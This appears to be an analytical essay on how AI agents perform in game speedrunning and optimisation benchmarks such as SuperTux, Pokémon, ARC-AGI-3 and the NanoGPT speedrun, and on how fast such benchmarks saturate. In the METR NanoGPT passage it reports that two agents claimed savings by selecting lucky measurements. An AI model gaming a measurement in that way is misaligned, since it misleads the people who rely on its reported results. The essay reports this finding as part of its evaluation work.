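Some agents need a trace to start from. GLM 5.2 reached the end of the SuperTux level only when given one, and no model finished Mario Kart 64 without one. In the Astray maze, with the game and its documentation withheld, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a trace of 2,338 frames, slower than the 1,697-frame trace it would otherwise have received.

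These results can also change from one run to the next. In the earlier version, GLM 5.2 finished SuperTux from scratch in 2,405 frames and Gemini 3.7 Flash failed. In the later version, Gemini finished in 1,951 frames and GLM 5.2 failed. GLM 5.3's result went from 1,845 frames to 2,087. The set-up may have changed between versions, but the differences are a good reason not to rank models on gaps of a few percent.

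### Letting the agent test 200 candidates per turn

In another experiment, Fujinuma and colleagues let the agent test up to 200 of its own traces each turn before submitting one. On SuperTux, they kept everything else fixed, including the slow starting trace.

| Game and model | From scratch | Given trace, one test per turn | Given trace, many tests per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperTux, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
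| SuperTux, Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| SuperTux, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| SuperTux, GLM 5.2 | Did not finish | 8,887 | 2,228 |
| Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 | Not reported | 5,643 | 2,314 |

With the extra tests, all four models escaped the slow route on SuperTux and finished four to five times as fast. The test budget mattered more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved fivefold with the larger budget, while the best and worst models given that budget were only about 20% apart. But the extra tests mostly made up for the bad start, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final result was only 4% better than the 1,918 frames it had reached from scratch with a single test per turn.

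Fujinuma and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1,847 frames are within 7% of the human record, or about two seconds slower. That figure is right if the game runs at 64 frames a second, which would make the record about 1,727 frames. But they also put the 1,918-frame trace at 118% of the record, which implies about 60 frames a second and a record of roughly 1,620 frames. At that rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be 14% slower than the record.

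GLM 5.2 came even closer on Super Mario Land, within 3% of the record, after testing about 220,000 traces in some 114 hours. The stated limit of 200 tests per turn would allow only 40,000 tests over 200 turns, or 20,000 over the 100 turns charted for this run in the earlier version. The limit most likely didn't apply here, since the agent could submit an unlimited number of runs per turn, according to the chart's caption. GLM 5.2 would then have averaged about 2,200 tests a turn, so its result, unlike the SuperTux experiment, doesn't show what 200 tests per turn can do.

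A person would need 96 days of nonstop play at record pace to make 220,000 attempts at the level. The human record for the level also comes from the opening of a full run of the game, which the player completed in one go. A tool-assisted run of the level would be a fairer comparison, and probably harder to match.

### Why short levels yield to search sooner

Search works well on a short level because each test takes little time and an edit that saves time has a decent chance of leaving the rest of the run intact. Suppose ten later moments in the level depend on exact timing. If each still works after an edit with probability 0.8, the whole trace works with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. An agent that tests 200 such edits will find about 21 that work, on average. It can keep the best one and search again from there.

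If the game has a hundred such moments, the probability falls to $0.8^{100}$, about one in five billion, so even 40,000 tests would almost certainly find nothing.

The numbers are invented, but a Pokémon trace has many more places where an edit can go wrong. Shifting the inputs by a few frames can change which wild creature appears or whether an attack hits. If the character then loses a battle, or is still in one when the inputs for walking begin, the remaining inputs do the wrong thing. Deleting a long delay from a Pokémon trace therefore usually means rewriting everything after it.

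Each Pokémon test also takes longer, because Opus 5's Pokémon trace has about 69 times as many frames as GLM 5.2's best Mario trace. If replaying took up most of the 114 hours, testing 220,000 Pokémon traces at the same speed would take about eleven months.

People who make tool-assisted runs avoid this problem by working on one passage at a time. With a save point after every ten moments, each passage in the example would be as easy to search as the short level. An agent that worked this way might improve at Pokémon much faster than the present results suggest. It would still have to work out the larger choices, such as which creature to train, because a choice that slows one passage may save more time in a later one.

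The only reported exception on Pokémon came from a change of this larger kind. In the earlier version, Kimi K3 shortened Opus 5's trace by 24.4%, mainly by avoiding the defeat in the gym. The later version reports no improvement above 1% for any model and doesn't explain what happened to Kimi K3's result. Even if the earlier result is correct, Kimi K3 still needed three times as many frames as the record.

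### Whether speed resists saturation

Fujinuma and colleagues concede that no finite benchmark is immune to saturation, but argue that speed resists it because "there is almost always a faster completion time waiting to be discovered". A finished run proves only that the game can be completed in that many frames. To prove that no faster run exists, someone would have to show that the game requires at least that many frames, or check every possible run. The researchers also cite a proof that Super Mario Bros. is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently as levels get larger. Players sometimes find big improvements very late, such as a major glitch in Super Mario Bros. discovered some 40 years after its release.

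The NP-hardness proof is weaker support than it seems, because it concerns levels of unlimited size, and a single fixed level may still be easy. The Astray maze, for example, is small enough to compute near-optimal solutions, as Fujinuma and colleagues point out in the earlier version.

More importantly, a benchmark can stop being useful long before anybody proves that a time is optimal. Suppose five models finish the first level of Super Mario Land in 2,250 to 2,260 frames, while repeated runs of the same model vary by 50. A run of 2,200 frames may well exist that nobody has found, but we could still learn almost nothing from the five scores about which model is better, because they differ by at most a sixth of a second, which is less than the variation between runs of one model. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, this level would be saturated if 2,250 frames were close to the best that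 seems attainable.

SuperTux may be getting close to this point. The three fastest traces built from scratch span 62 frames, about 3%, while GLM 5.3's results in the two versions of the paper differ by 242 frames.

In an experiment on Super Mario Bros., GPT-5.6 Sol received a tool-assisted run of the whole game from 2003, which takes 18,834 frames, and after 200 turns returned one that was three frames faster. The original could still be improved even though a skilled maker had worked on it frame by frame. The new run didn't set a record, because tool-assisted speedrunners had already published a faster one. Merging two other tool-assisted runs produced a run 26 frames faster than either. Three frames are a twentieth of a second, or 0.016% of the 2003 run, and a benchmark that had to distinguish models by such margins would need very reliable measurements.

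Scores can also bunch together far from the record. When the agents started from Opus 5's Pokémon trace, with one test per turn, no model improved the trace by more than 1%, so they all ended near 395% of the human time. The speed score hardly separates these runs better than a completion score, which would treat them as equal. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, which a larger budget might end.

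The claim holds up best for live Pokémon, where the models' times are far apart and even the best is much slower than the record. On short levels, speed probably saves less time. If agents may test as many traces as they like, a team can also improve its score by paying for more tests. The benchmark could prevent this by limiting the number of tests. It could instead count how many tests a model needs to match the record, which would remain informative even after every model could match it.

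### How scores rise with working time

The Mario and SuperTux results raise the question of how much an agent gains from working longer. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, covers far more tasks, 134 in all, including scientific analysis, programming, optimisation, mathematical proofs, and eight games and simulators. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, test their work as they go, and can submit it to a hidden test for a score. Five models attempted every task three times.

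Their average scores rise quickly and then level off. Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. *EdgeBench* describes such averages with the curve

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the scores approach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. A curve with a ceiling of 54.3, a halfway time of 50 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1.06 passes within 0.3 points of all six scores published for Opus 4.8. It predicts 52.8 points after 24 hours, so doubling the working time again would add only 1.5.

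The proposed explanation treats a task as a network of smaller problems. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached. Its rate of progress, measured against the logarithm of time, is

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t}=\beta\,x(1-x).$$

Progress is slow at first because the agent has solved few problems that could help it with others, and slow at the end because few problems are left. The logarithm comes from the assumption that each step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. That assumption is plausible, but the fit doesn't prove it, because other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

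The best of many attempts can improve through luck alone, so *EdgeBench* also uses 17 tasks to test whether agents learn from experience. Opus 4.8 reached 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run, but only 36.1 when given six separate two-hour runs and scored on the best one. The accumulated experience added about seven points. A speedrunning agent that remembers which edits failed should benefit in the same way.

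Extra working time makes up for a weaker model less here than extra tests did on SuperTux. GPT-5.4 took 12 hours to reach 39.3 points, about what Opus 4.8 had after two hours, and a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 31.0 after 12. A likely reason is that SuperTux scores a trace exactly within seconds, so even a weaker model can try thousands of variations. In most real tasks, a test takes longer or reveals less about what to change.

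The smooth curve applies only to averages over many tasks. Single tasks often have long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one task, an agent had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal, and only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably raised its best score. *EdgeBench* also warns that the curve can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks, and the streams showed that Pokémon has many. Fitting the curve to an agent's first few badges is therefore unlikely to predict when it will finish the game.

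Newer models also improve more in the same amount of time. On 18 tasks where models made similarly poor first attempts, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). *EdgeBench* estimates that the gain of the leading models doubles roughly every three months. If that continues, people may need to do less and less preparation before agents start improving quickly on a new game. The estimate covers well under a year, though, and ByteDance left out tasks that are hard mainly because of visual perception, which was one of the main difficulties in Pokémon.

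## How long other game and optimisation benchmarks lasted

AI systems have played whole Pokémon games in public for less than two years, so Pokémon alone isn't enough to judge whether its pace of progress is typical. On other benchmarks, agents have taken from under six months to eight years to reach a human standard. A dash in the table means no comparable human measurement is available.

| Benchmark | Launch | First serious score | Average-human level | Expert level or ceiling | Kind of system |
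|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | 2012 | 2015, close to a tester's level on 29 of 49 games | 2020, all 57 games | In some games | RL, trained separately on each game |
| Diamond in Minecraft | 2019 | 2022, diamond tools | – | – | Imitation of videos plus RL; RL alone in 2023 |
| NetHack | 2020 | 2021 | – | No contest entry finished in 2021 | Hand-written bots ahead of trained ones |
| VideoGameBench | 2025 | 0.48% at launch | – | – | General models |
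| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2020, about 20% | – | 97.5% by July 2026 | Program search, later general models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 2025, 24% | – | 90.4% by July 2026 | Small specialist, later general models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Mid-2026, 7.8% | September 2026, 62.7% | September 2026, 99.9% | General models |
| NanoGPT, optimiser track | Before May 2026 | May 2026 | – | Agents led in May 2026, then fell behind | Coding agents |

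### Atari, Minecraft and NetHack

In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which let researchers test agents on dozens of old Atari games. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network, an ancestor of the method behind the winning Emerald agent, reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first single method to pass the human baseline on every game in a larger set of 57. The last few games to be passed were those where a player must do a great deal before scoring anything. The human standard was modest, since the tester had practised each game for only about two hours, while the 2015 network trained on each for the equivalent of 38 days.

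A score doesn't measure how much practice an agent needed, which can fall even if the score stays the same. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a 2021 estimate by Dorner that the sample efficiency of deep RL doubled every 5 to 18 months, meaning that algorithms needed half as much experience to reach a given level.

Minecraft's diamond task took three or four years to solve. To get a diamond, the player has to make a series of better tools, each from materials dug up with the previous one. No team found a diamond in a 2019 contest that limited training. In 2022 an OpenAI agent made diamond tools after learning from about 70,000 hours of online videos, and in 2023 DreamerV3 found diamonds without any human examples, though in a version where blocks break faster. By 2026 a team of general models could finish the whole game.

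Progress has been much slower on NetHack, a dungeon game where death is permanent and the layout changes every time, so players can't follow a memorised route. Hand-written bots beat trained agents in a 2021 contest, and in late 2024 the best language models made less than 2% progress in NetHack on BALROG, a collection of games. VideoGameBench, which gives models 1990s games to play from the screen, had a best score of 0.48% when it appeared in May 2025. Both scores come from models that are now far out of date, so they show a slow start but not how today's models would do. NetHack is still a useful counterexample, because four years of public work on it before 2025 hadn't produced anything like the rise seen in Pokémon.

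### How ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people

The fastest case in the table is a set of games that nobody had played before. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, built 135 of them for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each is turn-based and takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player can use up to five keys, press an undo button and click on squares. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

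Only moves count towards the score, so an agent may think for as long as it likes. For level $l$, let $a_l$ be the agent's number of moves and $h_l$ the number for the median of the people who completed the level (the slower of the middle two if their number is even). The level score is

$$S_l=\left[\min\left(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)\right]^2.$$

In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, and the game score is

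$$E=\min\left(\frac{1+\dots+k}{15},\ \frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{15}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of levels completed and an unfinished level scores zero. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent matches the human number of moves on the first two levels, needs twice as many on the next two, and fails the last one. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. With each level weighted by its number, the agent scores 4.75 out of 15, or about 32%. Counting only completed levels would give 80%. An agent that solves most levels inefficiently can therefore get a low score on ARC-AGI-3. The test stops an agent that has used five times the human number of moves, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

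People don't all score 100% either. The foundation says humans can solve every game, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished. People who gave up on a level don't affect its human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official play logs that the average tester scored 48%. A player who completed everything with about 44% more moves than the median would get the same score. By this estimate, an agent passes the average tester at just under half the maximum score.

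### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. In April the foundation switched to the median player, which is easier to match, and rescored the models. Opus 4.6 took the lead with 0.50%, and Gemini scored 0.40%.

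Scores changed little for some months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about three months after GPT-5.5. He remarked that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. These results all come from the foundation's own minimal harness, so they show real progress.

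On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
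|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same date, so the difference doesn't reflect progress over time. It combines the effect of the harness with a difference in effort setting, because each figure is the best in its column. At maximum effort, the adapter adds 36 points.

OpenAI's researchers had already found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When the researchers retained the reasoning and used summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

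Neither feature contains anything about the games. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that all customers can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. The gains from such a harness may not carry over from one game to another. In early tests, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that Duke University researchers had written after seeing a few of the games, but it still scored 0% on another.

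A fair comparison over time therefore uses one kind of harness. With the Standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the summer of 2026. With memory features, OpenAI's models rose from 38.3% in July to 98.6% in September at maximum effort. The July figure comes from the public games and the September figure from the harder semi-private set, so the second comparison probably understates the improvement. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. The Next Web made this mistake in its launch coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

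With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one they completed. Later coverage, such as an EconoTimes report (2026) on Astra's results, gives the same two scores. The benchmark can still distinguish models in the Standard harness, but with the adapter Astra has almost no room left to improve.

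### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy (a validation loss of 3.28) as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. They publish their code, so each record builds on earlier ones. The record time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to 3 minutes a year later and under 2 minutes by April 2026. Like a game, the speedrun is attractive because anyone can measure the result, but its best techniques can also be useful elsewhere. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights, came out of the speedrun and is now widely used to train larger models.

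*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce past records. An agent started from the code for one record and tried to match the speed-up people achieved in the next. For example, if people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that reached 9.6 would have recovered 20% of the speed-up. Without hints, agents recovered no more than 20%. Pseudocode describing the change helped most, but agents still fell well short of the full speed-up. The best agent did considerably worse when it had to build each improvement on its own previous code.

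By August 2026 the results looked very different. The company behind Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gave 18 models a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, in 153 runs. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closes

$$\frac{3290-2726}{3290-2600}=81.7\%$$

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second with 53.6%.

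The two tests differ in almost every respect, so the rise from 20% to 81.7% doesn't mean that agents became four times as good at the same task.

| | 2025 reproduction test | 2026 optimiser runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reproduce one known improvement at a time | Find any improvements on a tuned baseline |
| Measure | Training time | Number of training steps |
| Changes covered | Model design, code, use of the hardware | Mainly the optimiser and its settings |
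| Effort | 20 search steps | Up to 8.7 days and hundreds of experiments |
| Help | None, or hints of three kinds | No hints and no internet |
| 100% means | The whole speed-up of one record | The claimed human record |

The longer runs made a large difference. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows Fable 5 at 3,010 steps after 24 hours, having closed 41% of the gap. Half its progress came later in the run, which included 811 experiments in all. Prime Intellect typically started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so Fable 5's result also partly reflects choosing the best of several attempts. Two runs of the same model in the same harness differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, or 8% of the gap. This difference is too small to explain Fable 5's lead over mid-ranked models, but it could easily change the order of models a few places apart.

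The human record is also uncertain, because the 2,600 steps come from a submission that the speedrun's maintainers had not yet accepted. If the true record were 2,700, Fable 5 would have closed 96% of the gap. The record had also fallen quickly. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published in May, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990 at the time. Three months later, the same result would have been well behind the human record.

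None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, all close to published ones, and the best models stood out in how they tested them. Weaker models tried an idea once and dropped it if the result was bad, even if the cause was a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after changing other parts of the program. Testing ideas this way is a research skill, and an agent would also use it to improve a speedrunning trace.

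### Starting from the record instead of the baseline

A third experiment suggests that the starting point matters a great deal. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied which kinds of change had set the NanoGPT records. It found that four records from late 2025 and early 2026 were credited to an AI agent alongside a person, so people didn't set every record alone. Teams had built all four agents specially for such research. METR then ran six models on the original speedrun, which is scored by time, starting from record 78, by which point the training time had fallen to 85.56 seconds.

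Each run could cost up to $10,000 and last five days. When METR rechecked the agents' final programs, Claude Opus 4.8 had saved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had saved nothing, because they had been selecting lucky measurements. Opus 4.8 did much better in Prime Intellect's test, where it cut the number of steps by 8.3% from the weaker baseline. The measures and budgets differ, but most of that gap is probably due to the easy improvements that people had already made by record 78.

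METR summarises each agent by an "expenditure horizon", the amount at which people would have achieved the same improvement as the agent. For budgets below that amount, the agent is better value than people. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% improvement. On that estimate, the horizons range from zero to $3,300, and Opus 4.8 has the highest. The result depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

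### The power law of speedrun records

Human speedrunners face the same diminishing returns. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, analysed 1,731 world records in 25 categories of popular games. If $R_t$ is the $t$th record in a category, they model the next improvement as

$$\ln\ln\frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}}=\alpha+\beta\ln t+\varepsilon,$$

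where $\varepsilon$ is random variation. Without that variation, the formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}}=e^{\alpha}t^{\beta}.$$

The left side is roughly the percentage improvement, so improvements shrink as a power of the number of records so far. On average, $\alpha$ is −2.484 and $\beta$ is −0.934, so each doubling of the number of records roughly halves the next improvement.

If a category's first record is 60 minutes, the second would be $60\,e^{-0.083}$, or about 55 minutes 12 seconds, since $e^{-2.484}$ is about 0.083. That is an improvement of 8%. The tenth improvement would be about 1% and the fiftieth 0.2%. The first ten improvements would take nearly 14 minutes off the record, bringing it to 46.3 minutes, and the next forty would take off about 7 more, bringing it to 39.4.

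Real records are much less regular. About one improvement in twenty is more than seven times larger or smaller than the curve predicts. The curve depends on the number of records rather than on time, so it doesn't predict how soon the next one will come. It also doesn't predict how low the records will eventually go. If $\beta$ is below −1, they approach a limit above zero, and otherwise they shrink towards zero. No game can be finished in zero time, but the estimates of $\beta$ are so close to −1 that the data don't reveal a limit.

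Records arrive too quickly to be just the lucky results of repeated attempts, so runners must be learning, attracting more people, or both. If they made attempts at a constant rate and never got better, each new record would take about 2.7 times as long to arrive as the one before. In practice, the gaps stay constant or grow slowly. A commenter on *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, an earlier study of such data, points out that human records depend on execution as well as discovery, because new techniques can be so difficult that even experts need many attempts. Tool-assisted runs would measure discovery alone.

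### How far the law applies to machine learning

Erdil and Sevilla fitted a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks, using 1,552 record scores on 435 tests. Since these scores are percentages, they measured improvements by the change in the log-odds of an error, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the error rate. Improvements shrank here too, but more slowly, with an exponent of about −0.57. The model predicted the next improvement with a typical error of 16.9%, against 24.0% for a forecast of no change. A model with exponential decay did almost as well, at 17.3%. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, which is too little data to tell which kind of decay is right, as Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* acknowledges.

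Erdil and Sevilla inferred from the slow decay that the benchmarks were far from saturation. But their data end in November 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the inference is weak evidence about tests built since then.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fit the pattern well. Its score isn't an ordinary error rate, so the same calculation gives only a rough comparison. As the best official score rose from 0.50% to 1.5%, 7.8%, 30.16% and 62.7%, the odds (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%) rose by factors of 3.0, 5.6, 5.1 and 3.9. For an average benchmark, Erdil and Sevilla's model would predict a factor of about 1.24 for the first improvement and 1.10 for the fourth. The actual factors were all far larger and show no clear decline. One reason may be that each improvement came from an entirely new AI model, whereas speedrunners refine a route bit by bit.

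The later NanoGPT records don't fit the power law either. METR found that the average size of improvements stayed steady between records 19 and 82, as did the estimated work behind each one. If the records had followed the average speedrunning curve, improvements would have become about four times smaller over that span. The power law describes long-running human speedruns well, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict how long an AI benchmark will last.

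### Why effort is hard to separate from better models

The ARC contests show that the number of people working on a benchmark is a poor guide to how quickly it is solved. In 2020, 913 teams competed on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, and the winner scored about 20%. In 2024, 1,430 teams competed and the best private score was 53.5%. In 2025, 1,455 teams competed on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and the winner scored 24% using a small 4-billion-parameter model. By July 2026, Opus 5, a general model, had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

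General progress alone may not have beaten years of concentrated effort, because AI companies can concentrate effort on a benchmark too, and they do it out of public view. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, believes that models have trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of the colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

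The cause of Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 is also unclear. The foundation credits better reasoning. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 and roughly tied with Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Both explanations may be partly right, but outsiders can't estimate how much each contributed because Anthropic hasn't published what it trained the model on.

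Better models also attract engineering effort, because people often start working on a benchmark when a new model makes progress look possible. Pokémon attracted developers after Claude 3.7 Sonnet made progress in the game. If effort and model quality rise in the same months, a chart of scores can't show how much each contributed.

### The benchmarks people don't remember

Looking only at famous solved benchmarks also makes benchmarks seem to last less time than they do. Suppose researchers launched ten benchmarks four years ago, and agents solved five of them after 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months but have not solved the rest. The solved benchmarks lasted a year on average, but half of the ten have lasted at least four years. The bias is worse for recent benchmarks, because one launched a year ago can appear on the solved list only if agents solved it within a year. Such a list would seem to show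 agents solving benchmarks faster and faster, even if their speed had not changed.

To avoid this, a study has to choose its benchmarks without looking at the results and count the unsolved ones too. Akhtar and colleagues come closest to doing this. They applied the saturation index described earlier to 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made no noticeable difference, but benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones. However, they took their benchmarks from major developers' technical reports, so tests that developers never adopted are missing. Few of the benchmarks are games, and the study doesn't measure how much work went into each score.

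METR's history of the NanoGPT speedrun is the best available example of how to measure the engineering effort behind a series of records. METR estimates that 38 people spent about 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000, on 82 records, and that ten of them produced 90% of the total speed-up. The hours are hard to estimate because much of the work may leave no trace in the code. METR interviewed only two contributors, who said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and otherwise relied on a language model to estimate hours from the code. For the six records where METR could compare the language model's estimates with the interviews, the language model's total was 37% too low.

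A comparable record for Pokémon would list, for every project, the hours people worked on the harness, the money they spent on models and chips, and the number of runs they made, including failed runs. It would also count the teams that gave up. None of the projects described earlier has published this. We know how long Gemini's first run through Blue took, but not how long Zhang worked on the harness during that time. Companies would have to add how much they trained their models on the game or on similar games. Researchers could then plot scores against effort for a single model, and compare models at the same level of effort.

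## Whether skill at a familiar game carries over to others

Engineering effort on one game is worth more if some of what it produces is useful for the next. It can produce a trained player, a harness and a method of building both, and each could carry over without the others. The networks that won the Emerald race could follow only one route, but another team could apply Bae's method to a different game by writing scripts, training networks to imitate them and refining those networks with RL. Most tests so far examine whether the player's skill carries over, usually by giving a language model trained on a lot of text about Pokémon a less familiar game to play.

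### Pokémon and Tuxemon

Fujinuma and colleagues included Tuxemon, the open-source relative of Pokémon, in SpeedrunBench partly to compare results on a famous game with those on a similar but obscure one. Ten models spent the same number of turns editing a working trace of each game, trying to reach the first gym in fewer frames.

On Pokémon, every model submitted at least one trace that was faster than the one it started from, but none saved more than 1%. Results varied more on Tuxemon, the less familiar game. GLM 5.3 saved 6.9% and Grok 4.6 saved 5.9%, but four of the ten models never submitted a trace that reached the gym.

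Fujinuma and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the two games. It is 1 if the models finish in the same order on both, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The result was −0.18. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one.

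Ten models are too few to support that conclusion. At a correlation of −0.18, the squared differences in rank add up to about 194, and a single model that came first on one game and last on the other would account for 81 of that. One unlucky run could therefore change the sign. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 0.5, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction.

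The Pokémon ranking is also a weak basis for any comparison, because all ten models finished within 1% of one another. Random variation in scores pulls a correlation towards zero. If $r_P$ and $r_T$ are the shares of the variation in each game that would show up again in a repeat of the experiment, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_P\,r_T}.$$

If $r_P$ is 0.2 and $r_T$ is 0.5, the expected correlation would be only about 0.32 even if skill at one game carried over perfectly to the other. With ten models, a negative result would then be unsurprising.

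The starting traces weren't comparable either. The Pokémon trace was Opus 5's live run, which took about four times as long as the human record and so contained plenty of waste. Tuxemon has no human record, so nobody knows how many of its trace's 105,400 frames were wasted. Saving 6.9% may have taken skill, or it may have meant deleting an obvious delay. The four failures may have happened because the models didn't know the game, or because the Tuxemon trace broke more easily than the Pokémon trace when its inputs shifted.

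A better test would start both games from traces that are equally far from the best known time and run each model several times. It should also include live play, where knowing the way matters more than in trimming frames from a finished route.

### Pokémon battles and 49 other benchmarks

Karten and colleagues compared Pokémon battles, rather than speedrunning, with a much wider range of tests. They had battle results for 16 of the 83 language models in BenchPress, a table of scores on 49 standard benchmarks. Their battle score estimates a model's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

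Standard benchmarks overlap a great deal. Scores on five of the 49 are enough to predict the other 44 to within about 7 points. A two-factor summary takes advantage of this overlap by giving each model just two numbers. In simplified form, it predicts model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ as

$$s_{mb}\approx \mu_b+a_m u_b+c_m v_b,$$

where $a_m$ and $c_m$ describe the model, $\mu_b$ is the benchmark's average score, and $u_b$ and $v_b$ are the weights that the benchmark gives to the model's two numbers. One of these numbers might roughly reflect general ability and the other a strength in one kind of task, though the calculation doesn't give them any meaning.

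This summary explains 91% of the variance in the standard scores but only 27% of the variance in the battle scores. If scores on both kinds of test had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical prediction error would be 6 points on a standard benchmark and 17 points in battles, compared with 20 points from guessing the average for every model.

No single benchmark predicted the battle ranking very well either. In absolute value, the strongest rank correlation was 0.77 and the average was 0.45. Some models with top scores on standard benchmarks did badly in battles, and some with low scores did well. Karten and colleagues call battling "nearly orthogonal" to standard benchmarks, meaning almost unrelated to them.

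That claim is too strong. With 16 models, unrelated scores would give an average correlation of about 0.2 by chance, so 0.45 suggests a real relationship. A correlation of 0.77 is also fairly high, even as the best of 49. The gap between 91% and 27% probably exaggerates the difference too, because the two factors were chosen to fit the standard benchmarks. But predictions from only five benchmarks also succeeded, which suggests that this choice explains only part of the gap.

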